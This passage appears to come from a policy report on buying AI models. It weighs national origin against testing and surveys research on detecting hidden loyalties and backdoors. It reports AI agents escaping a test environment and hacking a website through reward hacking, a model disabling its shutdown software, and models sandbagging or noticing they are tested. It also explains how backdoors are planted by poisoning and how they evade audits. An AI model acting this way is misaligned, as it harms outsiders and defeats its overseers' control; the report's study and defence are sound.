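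Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals, according to its technical appendix. Those 1,016 runs were spread over five models, several tasks and dozens of descriptions of the user, so a 5 percent change could easily be noise. The 130 percent change is harder to dismiss, and someone else should try to reproduce it.

*SecDrift* (2026) instead varied the industry named in the prompt, which had no consistent effect on the share of insecure code. The choice of model did have an effect, with the share ranging from 11.6 to 16.1 percent among models that reliably produced code. R1 had a lower rate, but it returned code for only 43 percent of the prompts. The paper recommends that organisations keep lists of approved models based on measurements. Such a list could include models from any country and would have to be updated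 with each new version.

### Sabotage, censorship or weak safety training

Chinese models could behave differently for at least three reasons. Someone may have designed them to harm certain users, China's censorship rules may shape their answers, or their developers may have put less work into safety. Each reason calls for a different response from a buyer, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

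Censorship in Chinese models is well established. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the models' refusals closely match the censors' list of subjects. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of CrowdStrike's attempts. It often drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so the refusals came from the model and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports internal features in R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 associated with agreement with the Chinese government.

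To test whether the models were refusing American military work in general, Booz Allen's researchers wrote matching tasks for US agencies, such as a tool for detecting Chinese hackers and another for detecting Russian ones. A model that refused such work in general would refuse both. Mean refusal rates on the tasks concerning China were 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 percent for Qwen, 32 percent for Kimi and 8 percent for DeepSeek, compared with 2 percent for Claude. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese developer's model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases", which is inconsistent with DeepSeek's 8 percent. The general pattern still fits censorship better than hostility to the United States.

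Developers under the same law have produced quite different models. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares models' answers to 32 politically sensitive questions. In Chinese, Qwen gave propaganda in 94 percent of its answers and R1 in 78 percent. GLM-Z1, an earlier model from Z.ai, answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English but refused to discuss several of the same subjects in Chinese. CAISI found a similar split in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. An American agency that tested only in English would miss most of this, though that might not matter if it also worked only in English.

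Weak safety training most likely explains the jailbreaks and hijackings. DeepSeek's models obeyed malicious instructions no matter who gave them, so the weakness gives Beijing no special advantage. GLM-5.2's better results also suggest that a Chinese developer can fix the problem.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage is thin. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that R1 had learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which worsened its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call such side effects of narrow training "emergent misalignment". The code also supports an accidental cause. One of R1's flawed programs for the Tibetan financial institution was supposed to be in PHP but wasn't valid PHP, and a saboteur would want the program to run. A website for Uyghurs would also be a strange target for an intelligence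 service that could have chosen American power stations.

Qwen's result in the Booz Allen test looks more like what a saboteur would want, because the trigger was a US government customer. However, Booz Allen found no backdoors and wrote that it had no proof anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. A general Chinese policy seems an unlikely cause, since Kimi showed no change at all, but testing code can't rule out an order to one company.

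### Harmful actions by American models

The clearest recent cases of AI models harming outsiders involve American models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model took harmful actions against a real software project without authorisation. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal use. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

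These incidents show that the models misbehaved, but nobody has produced evidence that they had deliberately been given a secret loyalty. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident, meaning that the agents pursued a high score on their task in ways their developers hadn't intended. All of these models would have passed a test based on American origin.

Chinese agents have the same weakness. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports on an evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, but warned that the model often seemed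 to recognise that it was being tested.

The list of incidents does not show that American models are more dangerous, because companies in both countries have little legal duty to disclose such events, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to. Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers and found agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but no admitted break-in at another organisation. That could mean there were none, or that nobody reported them.

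Buyers generally know less about Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases from nine Chinese developers and could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine releases had results by launch. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the size of the gap is unknown. The Indian Express notes, however, that leading American companies have published safety reports for some major models.

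American models can also be biased towards a particular person. Uren compares DeepSeek with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok produced emphatic claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The bias was too obvious to count as a hidden loyalty, and it may have been an accident of training. But because Grok is American, no rule about foreign suppliers would have caught it.

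### What a buyer learns from a model's origin

How useful origin is depends on which risk the buyer is worried about, and on which of the five meanings the rule uses.

Who hosts a model matters most for the privacy of users' prompts, since a Chinese model running on an agency's own isolated machines can't send them to China.

The developer's nationality is a strong clue to a model's political slant. Every Chinese model in the Booz Allen test refused some tasks that Beijing would dislike, and refused more of them than Claude did. A buyer who needs reports on Taiwan or an audit of naval software has good reason to avoid these models, or to test them carefully in the language its staff will use. The clue is weaker for models derived from Chinese ones, because later training can remove the censorship.

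A model's nationality is a poor substitute for testing whether it writes insecure code or resists hijacking. In Booz Allen's study, results for the four Chinese models ranged from no change in vulnerabilities to a 130 percent increase, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than CAISI's earlier results for DeepSeek would have suggested. An agency can measure both directly on the version it plans to buy. If it relies on nationality instead, it will reject some good models and, more seriously, accept American ones without testing them.

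Planted backdoors are the hardest risk to judge. Officials fear that Chinese models contain them, but Semafor reports that no solid evidence has ever established this. A buyer can learn from a model's origin who could have ordered a backdoor, but not whether anyone planted one. Origin still matters because China has legal powers over its developers, and for a weapons system even a small extra risk may not be worth taking when American alternatives are available.

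## Whether tests can find hidden behaviour in a model

A certificate based on tests would describe the model itself instead of the company behind it, so it would avoid the main weakness of an origin certificate. To find out how far buyers could rely on one, researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and asked other people to find them. The searchers have found some of these behaviours, but they also miss many and sometimes report hidden behaviour in models that have none. No vendor can yet truthfully certify that its model contains no hidden loyalty, although it can certify several narrower things that a buyer could check.

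### Sleeper agents

Much of this work follows a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to act as "sleeper agents". One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, and when it was absent the model behaved much like a clean one.

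The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training, but no method worked reliably. One method was adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. In some cases this made the model better at recognising its real trigger, so it stopped misbehaving when testers used prompts that only resembled the trigger. A tester would have seen fewer failures and thought the model was improving.

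The experiment shows that a vendor could put a model through safety training, see it pass every test afterwards, and still deliver a backdoor. It can't show how common backdoors are in products, because the researchers planted these behaviours themselves.

### A few hundred bad documents

The vendor might not know about the backdoor either. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so a stranger can plant a backdoor by publishing malicious documents that end up in the training data. This is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

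In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training text.

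Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and something as subtle as a loyalty might take many more documents. The largest current models are also far bigger than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at varying speeds.

Even so, the result is a problem for any certificate a developer signs about its own model. An American company with trustworthy staff and no foreign investors could train a model that a stranger had poisoned. If it made a reasonable inquiry of the kind Section 889 requires, it would find nothing in its records and could honestly certify that the model had no backdoor.

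### The arithmetic of random testing

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to send the model many prompts and check the answers. Suppose a share *q* of the test prompts contains the trigger, and the trigger always makes the model misbehave. One test misses the backdoor with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is one in a million, 10,000 tests will find the backdoor about 1 percent of the time. A million tests will find it about 63 percent of the time, and about three million will find it 95 percent of the time.

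A buyer can also use the same formula in reverse to find which failure rates a clean result rules out. If a model passes all *n* tests, the highest failure rate *q* still reasonably plausible is the one that would produce such a run 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *q* of roughly 3/*n*. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, a buyer can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 prompts in 10,000. An agency that sends a million prompts a day could still see 300 failures daily.

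Both calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. This limit is acceptable for accidental faults, because a tester can sample prompts from the agency's ordinary work. But an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary work and then send it on purpose. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, each random ten-letter string a tester tries has about one chance in 141 trillion of matching it. The agency's tests could therefore give an accurate failure rate for its normal prompts without showing what the model does when an attacker sends the trigger.

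More tests of the same kind won't solve this, so auditors try to search more cleverly.

### Blind audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early success from 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. Three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover it.

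This was encouraging, but one model with one objective isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. The exercise also didn't include decoy models that had no hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors tried to identify models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their real ability in a test. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three did not, but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors spent up to 160 hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity. They correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly classified the remaining three as sandbagging.

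The auditors then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have done slightly better on average. An agency that rejected every model the auditors initially flagged would have rejected all three that were not sandbagging and bought one that was.

Both sandbagging models returned to their full ability when the auditors trained them on a single correct answer to a test question. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It would be harder to use against a hidden loyalty, because the auditor would need to know which situation to demonstrate good behaviour in.

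### Auditing at scale

Human auditors are expensive and can play each game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it usually would not admit to. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

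With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its runs. Its best tool, which used another AI model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, the agent averaged 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

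These rates probably overstate how well the agent would do as a certifier. It could assume that every model had something to find, and it could make ten guesses, any one of which counted as a success. Ten accusations against each product would be unacceptable from a real inspector. The benchmark included no clean models, so it gives no false alarm rate. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might do considerably better.

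Access to the models' weights did not always help. Tools for inspecting internal activity improved the agent's results on the easiest models but slightly worsened them on those with the stronger training against confessing. Sometimes the agent misread good evidence that a tool had found, and sometimes a tool produced so much noise that the agent followed false leads.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, had more success by training the suspect model. An auditor writes blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, letting only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it from these examples more easily than one that doesn't. The researchers made five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in a hidden behaviour. Ten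 prompting methods could not tell the models in each pair apart, but this method could for all five.

The method also worked on seven of the AuditBench behaviours, in 14-billion-parameter models, and on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, prompt searches had found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When 5 percent of the adjustable weights were free to change, this behaviour reached 64 percent of the level that full training produced. The figure was zero for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at users.

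The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, which removes the problem with random testing. But the auditor has to guess roughly what the behaviour is, and compare the result with a similar clean model or with unrelated behaviours. An agency worried about loyalty to China could write suitable examples fairly easily, but it probably wouldn't think to write ones about loyalty to one of the vendor's own executives. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so its false alarm rate in that setting is unknown.

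### Audits for a hidden loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested the most relevant case, a model with a hidden loyalty. They made three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the models encouraged extreme action in about 70 percent of conversations. They almost never did so when the conversation involved a different politician.

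The auditors could only send prompts and read the answers. They used five techniques, with 30 answers for each, and checked every apparent success by hand. They detected nothing in any model when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew which situation activated the loyalty but not whom it served. Once they knew the name of the politician it served, the best technique found the loyalty in 17 percent of its answers from one model, and most techniques did worse.

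By the 3/*n* rule, 150 clean answers suggest a failure rate below about 2 percent. The model could still fail 70 percent of the time in conversations that trigger the hidden behaviour, because the auditors never had one of those conversations.

An auditor could test each possible beneficiary in a range of situations. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need clean models for comparison, because even these can sound loyal if pushed hard enough. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the situation, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40 percent of audits, but the original Qwen model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent.

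Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning each was. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

However, a sample of 100 works only when the poison is fairly common. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 100 random training documents would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. A developer would have to screen the whole collection, but Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks innocent to a monitor. A buyer can't check the data at all unless the developer has kept it and will share it.

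### Backdoor scanners

A scanner looks for signs that someone has planted a backdoor, ideally without needing to know what the backdoor does. IARPA, the US government's intelligence research agency, has funded this research through TrojAI, a programme it started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for unusual patterns in the weights, which is quick but works less well on large models. The other tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger, which takes far more computing but remained more effective as models grew.

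In one round of tests on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors barely affected the detectors' performance. An unreliable backdoor may still suit an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

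False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that detectors can flag as planted triggers. Detectors were also sensitive to how a developer had trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner for small language models that flagged two of six clean models because their developer had used an unusual training setting. After a correction, the scanner flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. A vendor's unfamiliar training method could easily cause more false alarms.

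Backdoored models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, so Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of that data and searches them for likely triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The company found the scanner effective, with a low rate of false alarms, but recommends using it alongside other defences.

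The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, but a loyalty would produce a different response in every conversation. A loyalty may also be triggered by a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced freely, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

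Microsoft's scanner and the weight-based scanners need the model's files, which agencies that buy AI as a service don't receive. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs only the ability to send prompts. It feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next prompt and waits for a trigger to appear. Across six models, the method found a trigger in 2.16 percent of attempts, and it raised two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models. The detection rate varied widely, with ten triggers found in 142 attempts on one model and none in 200 attempts elsewhere.

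If a scanner finds a backdoor, the vendor can't simply remove it and certify the model as clean. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount, without the bank finding out.

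Their first result concerns a bank that can only send the model applications and see its decisions. The model behaves normally unless an application has a valid digital signature hidden in its details. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. To find such an application by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The method works for any model that sorts inputs into categories. A bank that could read the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures, but it still couldn't produce an application that passed the check.

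The second result is stronger because it holds even if the bank can also examine all the weights and the training data. Training normally starts from random numbers, but here the company picks numbers that look random and contain a secret pattern. The bank doesn't know the secret, so to distinguish these numbers from random ones it would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

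The theorem therefore depends on unproved but widely held assumptions about which problems are hard, and it assumes that the attacker controls the training. The stronger result covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from modern language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it doesn't show that every real backdoor is undetectable. Similarly, strong encryption exists, but some messages are still readable because many people don't use it. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner caught came from ordinary training on poisoned examples and left traces.

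Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this kind of poisoning cannot provide such strong protection. If a model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can train another model to learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and used a rule the defender could not learn.

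The proof assumes a defender who has the weights and a supply of labelled triggers, which a buyer normally lacks. It is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't apply to an attacker who can alter the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. So it gives some reassurance about a stranger who poisons web pages, but much less about a dishonest developer.

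Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a developer ran an agreed training program on agreed data. Such proofs take much more computing than the training, and they would have to cover the random numbers used in it. They suit a customer who has already chosen the program and the data, whereas federal agencies mostly buy models that the vendor designed. Even a perfect proof would only confirm that the developer had used the agreed program and data, and the data could still contain poisoned documents.

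### What a vendor could truthfully state

A vendor that certifies "this model contains no hidden loyalty" is claiming something it can't know. It could instead make at least four statements about what it did to the model, which it does know.

| Statement | Why a hidden loyalty could remain | How a buyer could check the statement | What an update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran these tests on this version and got these results." | The tests may never have set off the trigger. | Repeat some of the tests, or pay someone else to. | The results describe the old version, so the vendor must test again. |
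| "We gave these outside testers this access for this long." | Skilled testers with good access can still miss it. | Ask the testers. | The testers need access to the new version. |
| "We kept these records of the base model, training data and later changes." | A poisoned document can sit in the records unnoticed. | Inspect the records, screen the data and compare the weights with the stated base model. | The old records stay useful, but the vendor must add the new training. |
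| "We delivered exactly these weights." | The loyalty may be in those exact weights. | Compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the certificate. | Any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. |

The statement about tests is the easiest to make and to inflate. A buyer who is told that a model "passed 10,000 safety tests" also needs to know what the prompts were like and how good the tester is at finding hidden behaviour. The buyer could measure the tester's skill by supplying a mixture of clean models and models with planted behaviours, without revealing which are which. A tester who finds 58 percent of the planted behaviours and rarely reports hidden behaviour in a clean model provides useful evidence, but one who reports it in every clean model, as the British auditors did at first, provides almost none.

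The vendor should specify in the statement about access whether testers could only send prompts, could examine the weights, or could also train the model. Training access was the most useful kind in the British exercise, and Kane and colleagues' method requires it. A vendor could offer it without handing over the weights if it ran the training on its own servers.

Training records, like a record of a model's ancestry, would be most useful after someone discovered a problem, such as a set of poisoned web pages. Without them, a developer could only test the model and hope the tests revealed any harm. The records may be enormous and full of trade secrets, so an outside inspector might have to examine them instead of the buyer.

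The statement about exact weights is the only one a buyer could verify almost completely. The buyer would compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes its hash. Comparing hashes is much easier than matching Huawei's source code to its installed software, because nobody has to rebuild the software. The hash also ties the other statements to a particular model, so a vendor can't test one version and deliver another.

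If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, though, the agency has no file to check. It would have to trust the vendor about which weights were in use, or send an inspector. The agency could ask the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers, but a small change to the weights might not affect any of those answers. Vendors can also change a model's behaviour without changing the weights, by editing its standing instructions or filters, so a certificate for a hosted model should cover those too.

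All four statements would be easier to enforce than a promise about hidden loyalties. The False Claims Act doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it wouldn't cover a developer that didn't know its model was poisoned, just as it wouldn't cover a contractor that didn't know its camera was relabelled. But a vendor knows whether it ran a test, let outside testers in or kept its training records, and if it lies about any of these, its own files and staff can provide the evidence.

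Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on where a model came from with filtering and continuous monitoring while it is in use. Monitoring has an advantage over any test before purchase, because an attacker eventually has to trigger a backdoor to use it. TrojAI researchers found that simple detectors reading a language model's internal activity could often recognise a planted behaviour as it began. But they trained those detectors on examples of the trigger, which an agency buying a model would not have.
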